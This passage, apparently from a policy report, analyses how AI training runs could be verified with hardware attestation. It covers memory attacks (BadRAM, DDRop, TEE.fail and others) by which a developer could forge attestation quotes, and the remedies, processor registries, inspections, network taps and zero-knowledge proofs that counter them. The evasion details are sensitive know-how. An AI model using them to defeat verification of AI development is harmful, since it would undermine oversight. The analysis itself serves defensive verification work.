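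Whether such an attack comes to light may depend on the developer's staff. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews relatively simple to set up, but say their effectiveness is unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are to the developer, while interviews depend on how well the accomplices can lie. Baker and colleagues also cite reporting that AI companies have sometimes suppressed whistleblowers.

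Installing interposers in 1,000 servers would involve many people, any of whom might talk. Copying one key might involve only two or three engineers, so the chance of a leak gives little assurance to a verifier who accepts a single quote for the whole run. In both cases, the people who prepared the undisclosed dataset would know about it even without attestation. The forgery adds to the people who could expose the developer only those who help with it and understand its purpose, and a technician who installs an unfamiliar part may not understand it.

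Self-attestation can also do harm if it leads a verifier to skip other checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* reserves serious efforts to rule out deception for its higher levels of assurance, where auditors examine the company's models, computing hardware and decision-making. A valid quote can't replace that work, but it gives auditors specific statements to test. For example, they can compare the 1,000 processor certificates with purchase records, or ask engineers separately which datasets they loaded in March.

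The weight a quote deserves depends on what the verifier is worried about. A customer who trusts the developer but fears hackers in its network can give it considerable weight. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, signed certificates should be particularly useful when trust is low, such as between commercial or geopolitical rivals. But a rival has the strongest reason to tamper with its own machines, and a state could easily afford 1,000 interposers. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about that case, seeing severe security challenges in relying on features built into AI chips. They expect such checks to remain open to circumvention until substantial further research is done.

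## Changes to processors, memory and firmware

An owner can forge evidence about a training run because server processors encrypt memory deterministically and keep no record of what they last wrote there. Manufacturers could correct both weaknesses, but mostly in future processors. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has ruled out using microcode to change the encryption engine in existing processors. The Battering RAM researchers told SecurityWeek that software and firmware updates cannot fix their attack. Owners of installed servers can add start-up checks, turn on a stricter integrity mode if the processor has one, and run software that disguises its secret data.

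### Checks at start-up

A search for memory aliases needs only a few dozen memory accesses at start-up and does not slow the server afterwards. Manufacturers can add it to servers they have already sold. MiTAC Computing, a server maker, lists the BIOS versions that contain AMD's fix for BadRAM. Intel says that the firmware on Intel servers also locks the memory settings before it enables confidential computing, so that software cannot create an alias later.

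Repeating the search during training would add little protection. Suppose an owner needs an alias for one second a day, and the firmware searches 24 times a day at random moments. Each search has a 1 in 86,400 chance of falling in that second, so the firmware would catch the owner about once in 3,600 attempts.

An alias search also misses DDRop. Intel foresaw a software version of this attack, listed by Johnson and colleagues, in which software changes a memory module's configuration so that writes do not persist. Locked settings prevent the software version, but an interposer can stop writes from persisting without changing any settings.

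In principle, firmware could catch a discarded write by reading the data back. After clearing a page table, the TDX module would remove its cached copy, read the page from memory and stop if it found the old contents. This would add a memory read to every write the module checks, and it would protect only the module's own data, leaving the training program's memory exposed.

### Detecting an interposer

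When a server starts, it adjusts the timing of its memory signals until it can read and write reliably, a process called memory training. An interposer lengthens the signal path and adds components to it, so firmware could compare the timings with reference values and stop the server from starting if they differed too much.

This check would require few resources, but there is little public evidence on how well it would work. Timings vary between modules and with temperature, so limits strict enough to catch a good interposer would also reject servers that had not been tampered with. DDRop is a discouraging example, because its interposer runs at the memory's normal speed and the servers started with it installed. The owner also controls the BIOS, so a verifier could rely on the result only if trusted firmware measured the timings and put them in the signed report.

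Memory speed would be easier to check. De Meulemeester and colleagues note that the earlier DDR5 interposers needed a slower bus. If the signed report included the bus speed, a verifier could spot an unusually slow server and reject it. This would make an attack like TEE.fail more expensive but would not prevent it, because commercial analysers can record memory traffic at normal speed.

### Cryptographic integrity

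Intel's cryptographic integrity mode adds a keyed check value of about 28 bits to each 64-byte line. In ordinary memory, these values would take up about 56 GB per terabyte. Intel stores them in the space for error-correction codes instead, so the mode uses no extra memory or bandwidth but corrects fewer memory errors.

The integrity mode also protects better against Rowhammer, a software attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. A wrong guess at a check value can set the attacker back. If the TDX module itself reads a line that fails the check, the processor shuts down the mode in which the module runs, which affects every confidential VM on the server.

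An owner can turn the mode on if the processor supports it, but cannot add it to older processors. *SecScale* (2024), which proposes a TEE design for servers, notes that the mode also leaves replay attacks possible.

### Masking secrets in software

Software can hide repeated values by adding fresh random bits to the data on every write, as Intel suggests. Storing an 8-byte secret with 8 random bytes doubles the memory it uses, but its ciphertext should then repeat only after about four billion writes, far more than a signing operation needs.

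A training program would have to mask only its keys and the values it calculates from them, so the extra memory would be negligible. Finding and repairing every leak is the larger burden, as Deng and colleagues found many in common cryptographic libraries.

Masking can protect machines already in use, including Intel's own attestation enclaves if Intel rewrites them. Johnson and colleagues describe the provisioning certification key as tied to the platform's trusted computing base, the components its security depends on. If Intel released a masked enclave as a new version, the server should get a new key, and verifiers could refuse keys copied from the old enclave. Intel did not offer such a rewrite in its response to WireTap and Battering RAM. Masking does not stop DDRop or Battering RAM, because an attacker can restore masked data as easily as any other data.

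### Encryption that varies with each write

A processor could do the masking for all software by including a counter in the encryption, as the original SGX did. Intel and AMD would have to build this into new processors. At the ratio in Gueron's layout, a terabyte of data would need 128 GB of counters.

Counters alone would defeat WireTap and TEE.fail, but an attacker who can also interfere with memory could roll the counters back. Depending on the cipher, a rollback could leak more than today's encryption does. With the original SGX's cipher, for example, the ciphertext is P xor X, where P is the plaintext and X depends on the counter. If a rollback causes X to be reused, the attacker can xor the two ciphertexts to get the xor of the two plaintexts.

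Suppose DDRop discards the write that advances the counter, so the processor uses the same X twice. Let X be 1001 and the two plaintexts 0101 and 0011. The ciphertexts are then 1100 and 1010. Combining the ciphertexts gives 0110, the same result as combining the plaintexts, because X cancels out. An observer who knows one plaintext can therefore calculate the other. A designer could limit the damage by putting the counter in the tweak of AES-XTS, so that a repeated counter would reveal only whether the data had changed.

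### Counters with a hash tree

The original SGX prevented such rollbacks with its integrity tree, the established way to provide freshness for memory outside the processor.

The main overhead is extra memory traffic, which *SecDDR* (2022), a design for secure memory with less overhead, also identifies as the cause of the slowdown. *Performance Analysis of Scientific Computing Workloads on Trusted Execution Environments* (2020) compares SGX, which protected memory with a tree, with AMD's SEV, which had no tree. SGX could protect 128 MB, while SEV could protect all of the server's memory.

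Extending the SGX integrity tree to protect 512 GB of memory instead of 128 MB would take four more levels. In the worst case, a read would then fetch ten lines of memory instead of six, or 640 bytes of traffic for 64 bytes of data.

The average would be lower for a program that reads memory in order, because eight neighbouring lines share one line of counters. Much of a training job's memory traffic also stays on the GPUs, so the job might slow down less than a database would. Gueron's 5.5% average was measured on client SGX, so it is of little use for estimating the slowdown here.

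A processor could reduce the overhead by using the tree only for the page tables, the TDX module's control structures and the signing keys. Page tables for a terabyte of memory in 4 KB pages have about 268 million 8-byte entries, which take up about 2 GB. That is 16 times what SGX protected, so the tree would need only two more levels. This hypothetical design would block DDRop's route to a false measurement, but the training program's own data would still lack freshness.

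Another option is to protect the memory bus the way Intel already protects the link between processors. The processor and the memory module would each count messages and include the count in the encryption. An observer would see no repeated ciphertext, and a discarded write would make the two counts differ. This would avoid a counter for every line, but it would need new memory modules with their own keys, and the owner could then attack the modules.

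### Memory inside the processor package

Interposers work because the memory bus runs through a connector that someone can reach. If the memory is in the same package as the processor, there is no connector and no separate module to alter. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs already have their main memory in the package.

In their BadRAM talk, De Meulemeester and colleagues named highly integrated memory and strong cryptography as the two principled remedies, and listed inflexibility and limited size as the drawbacks of integrated memory. The manufacturer fixes the capacity, so a server's owner cannot add memory or replace a faulty module. Integrated memory also cannot be added to processors that are already installed. Data that does not fit must go in external memory, where it needs other protection. The 2 GB of page tables would be a good use for a small amount of internal memory, which would give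 them freshness without an integrity tree.

An owner can still open the package. This takes more skill than fitting an interposer and may destroy the chip, but a developer can practise on spare processors.

### Tamper-responding enclosures

A tamper-responding enclosure surrounds the electronics with sensors and erases the keys inside when it detects an intrusion. Banks already keep keys in hardware security modules protected this way. An AI server is much harder to enclose, because its GPUs give off several kilowatts of heat and technicians need to replace failed parts.

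TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* describes physical protection for another class of product, AMD's Versal TR family, which combines processors with reconfigurable logic for uses such as defence and financial technology. AMD bonds a layer of sensors to the back of the chip, where an attacker could otherwise use infrared light to watch the transistors or a laser to disturb them. The chip does not start if someone has tampered with the layer or removed it.

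Each model has a standard counterpart with the same computing resources, so customers can develop on the standard chip and switch later. Samples are due in the second half of 2027. AMD cautions that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof" and that the protection covers only specified attack methods. TechRadar gives no prices. It cites researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute who in 2024 called such defences highly effective but expensive and highly customised.

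A sensor layer on the back of an EPYC processor would not stop any of the five memory attacks, because they target wiring or modules outside the chip. The enclosure would have to cover the memory as well, and it would have to be in place before the owner could copy a key, so a verifier could not rely on an enclosure that the developer fitted to its own server.

### Which remedies stop which attacks

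The table assumes that each remedy works as designed and covers all the relevant data. WireTap and TEE.fail share a column because both read repeated ciphertext.

| Remedy | BadRAM | Battering RAM | WireTap and TEE.fail | DDRop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alias check at start-up | Stops it: the alias already exists | No: the alias appears later | No: they create no alias | No: it creates no alias |
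| Interposer detection at start-up | No: it uses no interposer | Possibly: the device may change signal timing | Possibly: the cheap versions slow the bus | Doubtful: it runs at normal speed |
| Cryptographic integrity | Stops it: lines written through an alias fail the check | Partly: replayed lines still pass | No: they change no data | Partly: it protects only VMs with other keys |
| Masking in software | No: masked data can be old | No: masked data can be old | Stops theft of masked keys | No: masked writes can disappear |
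| Counters without a tree | No: the attacker can restore old counters | No: the attacker can restore old counters | Stops them: ciphertext does not repeat | No: old counters stay in memory |
| Counters with a tree | Stops changes, but reveals where writes occur | Stops it: old data fails the check | Stops them: ciphertext does not repeat | Stops it: old data fails the check |
| Memory in the package | Stops it: there is no module to alter | Stops it: the bus is out of reach | Stops them: the bus is out of reach | Stops it: the bus is out of reach |
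| Tamper-responding enclosure | Mostly: software may still rewrite unlocked modules | Stops it: fitting the device erases the keys | Stops them: fitting the device erases the keys | Stops it: fitting the device erases the keys |

### When the owner attacks its own VM

AMD's separate VM keys and Intel's check values help keep one tenant from changing another's VM. DDRop showed that these measures do not stop an owner from altering a VM's records through that same VM. Counters with a tree would also protect the verifier, because even the VM's owner cannot roll back the counters on the chip.

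Intel could make DDRop's published attack harder by encrypting page tables and control structures with a key that no VM uses. Data a VM left behind would then decrypt to random-looking page-table entries, and the VM could not write a chosen measurement. The change may require new hardware, because the processor reads the page tables to translate addresses. It also would not provide freshness, so an attacker might still replay an old measurement, as BadRAM did on AMD's servers.

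Masking protects a key inside the approved program, but an owner who can falsify the measurement can run a different program that doesn't use masking. Even complete memory protection would not stop attacks on the processor itself. In 2025, researchers extended voltage attacks to a Zen 4 desktop processor. AMD again placed such attacks outside its threat model, according to TechRadar.

### What manufacturers have offered in 2026

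Intel revised its paper on memory protection in April 2026. The paper says that future processors may support additional encryption modes, but does not describe them or promise freshness. The revision history lists only updated key definitions.

AMD declined in September to mitigate a physical fault-injection attack on DDR5 servers. TechRadar notes that the Versal TR announcement does not change the threat model for EPYC processors.

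Chuang and colleagues call for more research into encryption that covers large memories without giving up the protections of the original SGX. A design adopted now would protect only new servers, and a verifier would have to refuse evidence from older ones to benefit from it.

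## Evidence about where machines are and who can reach them

For a run on today's servers, a verifier can ask someone other than the developer to vouch for where the machines are and who can open them.

An attestation report identifies the processor but not the building it is in. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives an example from Google Cloud. Google publishes the firmware that starts its confidential VMs, so anyone could run it on a TDX server in their basement, and the resulting attestation quote would look just like one from a Google data centre. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) call the missing evidence Proof of Cloud, meaning cryptographic proof that a confidential workload runs on hardware in a known operator's facility.

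### Lists of approved processors

The Intel certificate that comes with a TDX quote contains a platform provisioning ID, a number unique to the processor. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) proposes that cloud companies publish the IDs of the processors in their data centres. A verifier would reject any processor whose ID was not on the list. A developer wanting to keep its cloud company private could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the processor was on an approved list without revealing which processor it was.

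Such a list lets the verifier reject quotes signed with keys stolen from machines outside it. Suppose a host lists processors 1 to 1,000, and a developer copies the key of processor 5,000 in its own laboratory. The developer can write anything in a forged quote, but Intel's certificate for the copied key contains the number 5,000, so the verifier rejects the quote. A quote signed with a key copied from processor 17 would still pass. The list therefore helps only if the host keeps the developer away from the listed machines.

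Google now offers a list of this kind for TDX. Flashbots, a blockchain organisation, has added the list to its verification software and says a single web request shows whether an ID belongs to a Google machine. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* also describes a second check, on the particular virtual machine. The list covers only Google's own hosts.

Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsements, is open to any hosting company. The owner signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to it, and the verifier compares the machine's identifier in that statement with the one in Intel's certificate. This identifier changes when the owner resets the processor to factory settings. After a suspected theft, the owner can reset the machine and endorse its new identifier, and quotes forged under the old one will no longer match. The format is still a draft, *A CoRIM Profile for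 Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), which was updated in July. Intel has also released the first version of a tool that extracts the identifiers, according to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on the company's forum.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which involves people from outside the hosting company, keeps a public registry that links processor identifiers to the facilities where the machines are. zkVerify (2025), a member, says several members check and sign each entry. According to *TEE Anchor*, registration can require members to witness the machine in person, and a new entry needs a majority vote. This process is slower than a company signing its own list, but the verifier doesn't have to rely on the host's word alone.

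### TEE Anchor

*TEE Anchor*, published in September 2026, describes a single method for any organisation to vouch for its machines, whether they use Intel, AMD or Arm processors. To register a machine, an administrator takes the processor's identifier from evidence that the manufacturer has certified. The organisation then puts the identifier in a certificate signed with its own key. After the usual attestation checks, the verifier checks the organisation's signature and compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the machine's attestation evidence.

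The organisation can revoke its certificate for a machine as soon as it sells the machine or suspects tampering, without waiting for Intel or AMD. The verifier itself still checks the manufacturer's evidence, so the organisation can't make an unapproved program pass just by signing for the machine.

Acompany, the Japanese firm behind the design, built a prototype and measured each operation at least 200 times. The extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds for a TDX quote, which lengthened local verification by 36%. Registering a machine took between 5.7 and 7.1 milliseconds. The Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware was available. The check added little work in these tests, but they did not cover the physical security of any site.

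The design assumes that an attacker cannot physically reach the organisation's machines, and it makes the organisation responsible for its own premises and suppliers. A developer could use the tool to sign certificates for its own servers and every check would pass, but the certificates would only confirm that the servers belonged to the developer, which the verifier already knew.

### Adding evidence from a second chip

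Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records and signs hashes of the software the machine starts. A data-centre company can certify the TPMs in its buildings. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) uses the TPM's signature as a second signature in a design called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA).

Two genuine signatures can come from different machines. A developer could run a confidential VM on its own server and forward the verifier's TPM request to a server it rents from Google. DCEA therefore has the confidential VM put the hash of the TPM's signing key in its TDX quote. The verifier also compares the start-up measurements in the two pieces of evidence. On a rented server where the customer installs the hypervisor, the signing key works only if the machine started with the approved hypervisor.

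DCEA's security proof assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signature. If the developer had a stolen Intel key, they could forge a quote containing the hash of the Google server's TPM key. The verifier would still need to check the processor's identifier against the host's list. DCEA is also slower than TEE Anchor, whose paper cites delays of about 300 milliseconds for a virtual TPM and 550 for a physical one. Both delays are short compared with a training run.

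Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a certifying authority could vouch for hardware on a company's own premises, using tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion detectors. This would suit a developer that cannot move its training elsewhere. The authority would have to control the enclosures and records itself, because the developer could otherwise fake them.

### Who would have to collude

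DCEA treats the data-centre company as a disinterested third party. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a company that physically attacked its own servers would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. This is plausible for a large cloud company with thousands of unrelated customers, but less so for a host that has invested in the developer. Suppose a false claim about training adds $10 billion to the developer's value. A host that owns 10% of the developer gains $1 billion, while an unrelated host gains only the rent. A host without shares may also be reluctant to lose a developer that provides half its revenue. The verifier therefore needs to know about the host's shareholdings and contracts as well as its identity.

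An independent host has no stake in the claim, which restores the separation of roles that Intel and AMD designed for. But a developer that rents whole servers and installs its own hypervisor still has the software access that DDRop and TEE.fail require, and needs only someone to fit the interposer.

| Who runs the site | Who must take part in a physical attack | Who must take part in an attack from the hypervisor |
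|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer alone | Developer alone |
| Investor or partner, which also runs the hypervisor | Developer and a host that may profit from helping | Developer and a host that may profit from helping |
| Independent host, but the developer runs the hypervisor | Developer and someone who can open the servers | Developer alone |
| Independent host, which also runs the hypervisor | Developer, someone who can open the servers and a hypervisor administrator | Developer and a hypervisor administrator |

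Who runs the hypervisor matters because recent attacks on SEV-SNP, such as Staleus, need no physical access. DCEA can reveal an unapproved hypervisor on TDX, but not yet on SEV-SNP, which lacks the runtime measurements that DCEA compares. A verifier that accepts AMD servers should therefore ask the independent host to run the hypervisor too.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that an interposer attack in a large data centre is hard to hide because someone has to obtain the equipment, get it past guards and biometric locks, install it in a live server and retrieve the data. A developer working with an insider could supply the equipment and analyse the data itself, so the insider might only have to install the equipment. The developer would still depend on someone it doesn't employ, who could report it.

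The essay also warns that governments can secretly compel cloud companies to give them access to customers' data. A government that wanted a false training claim to succeed might similarly pressure a host to admit a technician. If two rival states check each other's developers, neither should treat a data centre in the other's territory as independent, whoever owns it.

Even an honest host's records can be out of date. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that if a colluding data-centre operator removed an endorsed machine from the building, it would continue to pass until the endorsement expired or the owner updated its inventory. If a host issues 90-day endorsements and a server leaves on the second day, its owner could have almost three months of unsupervised access to it. Shorter endorsements reduce that time only if someone confirms that the server is still there before renewing them.

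A second host can also help reveal false results. When several operators run the same workload, one honest operator is enough, because its output will differ from a false one. A developer could have an independent host repeat a random sample of its training steps from saved checkpoints. The second host would need the data and weights for those steps, so the developer would have to expose its secrets on another company's premises to gain credibility. Both sites would also have to produce identical results from identical inputs, which GPUs do not do by default.

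### Random inspection

If the developer keeps its own servers, the verifier can send inspectors to open some of them. Suppose there are N servers, of which m contain an interposer, and the inspectors open k at random. The chance that they find at least one interposer is:

P = 1 − C(N−m, k) / C(N, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With four servers, one of them altered, there are six ways to choose two. Three of the six pairs leave out the altered server, so the chance of finding it is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

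The table gives results for 1,000 servers.

| Altered servers | Chance of finding one by opening 100 | Servers to open for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | More than 99.9% | 29 |
| 10 | 65% | 258 |
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 0 | 0% | Impossible |

Inspection works best when every server must attest its own work. If the verifier accepts one quote for the whole run, the developer needs to alter only one server, and inspectors would have to open almost all the servers to be confident of finding the altered one.

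The formula holds only if inspectors recognise every interposer they see. If they miss half of them, the chance of finding at least one of ten interposers by opening 100 servers falls from 65% to about 40%. The owner must also be unable to predict which servers will be opened, and inspectors must visit while the interposers are installed, which for DDRop means during training.

In the last row of the table, a developer uses a key stolen from a machine elsewhere. None of the 1,000 servers has been altered, so the inspectors could open them all and find nothing. Inspection therefore also needs a list of approved processors. The inspectors record the identifier of every processor at the site, and the verifier rejects quotes from any other processor.

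To forge a quote that matches the inspectors' list, the developer would have to steal a key from a listed processor, but it may have done so before the inspectors arrived. On Intel servers, the inspectors could watch the developer reset each processor to its factory settings and then list only the new identities. Quotes forged under the old identities would not match the list. *TEE Anchor* mentions a similar reset as an option for an organisation installing a machine.

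The developer could also copy a key after the reset. TEE.fail required observing only one signing operation, so the interposer might be in the server for only an hour. In a two-month run of about 1,440 hours, occasional visits by the verifier would probably miss it. The verifier would need seals that show whether anyone has opened a server, or cameras and guards that the developer does not control.

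### Monitoring equipment that the verifier controls

Processor lists and inspections make it harder to forge a quote, but the verifier still relies on a key inside the developer's processor. A low-trust computing design, circulated as a working draft in 2026, removes that reliance. It is meant for agreements between rival states, where neither side is assumed to trust the other's chips.

The verifier installs network taps, simple devices that copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers. The taps hash the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes, while the developer stores the traffic. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The developer must load the matching data into a closed set of computers at the site, which check it against the hashes to detect substituted data and repeat the computation.

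The developer also needs protection, because the verifier's equipment handles the developer's secrets. Optical splitters give the developer a copy of everything that leaves the taps, so it can confirm that the taps send only hashes. Both sides can inspect the splitters, which contain no processor that could hide a malicious function. In the closed environment, each side checks the results on its own computers, and the two must agree before anything goes to the verifier.

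Suppose the developer claims to have trained on datasets A and B but secretly also used C. If C passed a tap during training, the developer could not explain the recorded traffic with A and B alone. But the taps would not record C if it was already on a disk inside the monitored area. The verifier could fill all unused memory and storage with random data before the run, then demand random parts of it back at short notice. A developer that had kept C there would have had to delete some of the random data, and could not return the deleted parts in time. The servers cannot be used while the verifier fills them.

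Training is harder to monitor than answering users' requests because the servers exchange huge amounts of data at every step. The taps would have to enclose the whole cluster or record only a random sample of that traffic. The design also assumes that the developer has no hidden connection, for example by radio or through the power lines, and that guards or cameras protect the equipment. It does not cover data centres that the verifier doesn't know about.

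Companies already sell similar taps for recording traffic at stock exchanges, but the complete system has been proposed and not built. Unsolved problems include how to install it safely, how to replay the computation exactly, and how to decide whether a mismatch is a fault or an attempt to cheat.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

The low-trust design repeats computations on private data inside the closed environment. A zero-knowledge proof would let the developer show that a computation was correct without putting private data into equipment the verifier controls. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that such proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that a different method could reduce the extra cost to between 2% and 10%.

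Before training, the developer publishes hashes of its dataset, its initial weights and a private description of the training procedure. During the run, it publishes hashes of six sets of intermediate numbers for each layer of the model at every step. The verifier's taps separately hash the messages between servers. The verifier then chooses a step at random, and the developer repeats it on its own GPUs. Finally, the developer produces a proof that the procedure, data and weights it hashed before training lead to the recorded numbers and messages.

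Most of the saving comes from checking results instead of repeating the whole calculation inside the proof. A training step consists mainly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and the proof recalculates 4,605 randomly chosen entries of the result. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is at most 0.99^4605, or about 1 in 10^20. If only one entry in a million is wrong, the chance that the sample includes a wrong entry is less than 0.5%.

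Without the taps, the developer would supply every hash and could invent a consistent record of a computation that never ran on the cluster. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also allow for a network card that attests its own firmware, which would be easier to install but which they consider weaker than a tap the auditor owns. The card would also bring back the original problem, because the verifier would rely on a signing key in a device on the developer's premises.

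The estimated overhead would be $2 million to $10 million for a model with 405 billion parameters and a training budget of $100 million. Most of this comes from making the GPUs produce exactly the same numbers each time, which slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% in tests on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight GPUs. Nobody has measured the whole system at the larger scale.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The riskiest problem involves backpropagation, the part of training that calculates how to change each weight. They say nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with even a million parameters, and that a fundamental obstacle to doing so would require redesigning the protocol. They also lack a reliable way to match the messages on the network to the numbers in the training program.

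The first version covers only pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a large dataset, and only for dense models, which use all their parameters for every piece of text. It excludes reinforcement learning, runs that span several data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are increasingly important to the most capable systems. The taps also don't capture traffic between GPUs in the same server, so part of the computation there could differ from the declared procedure without changing the messages the verifier records.
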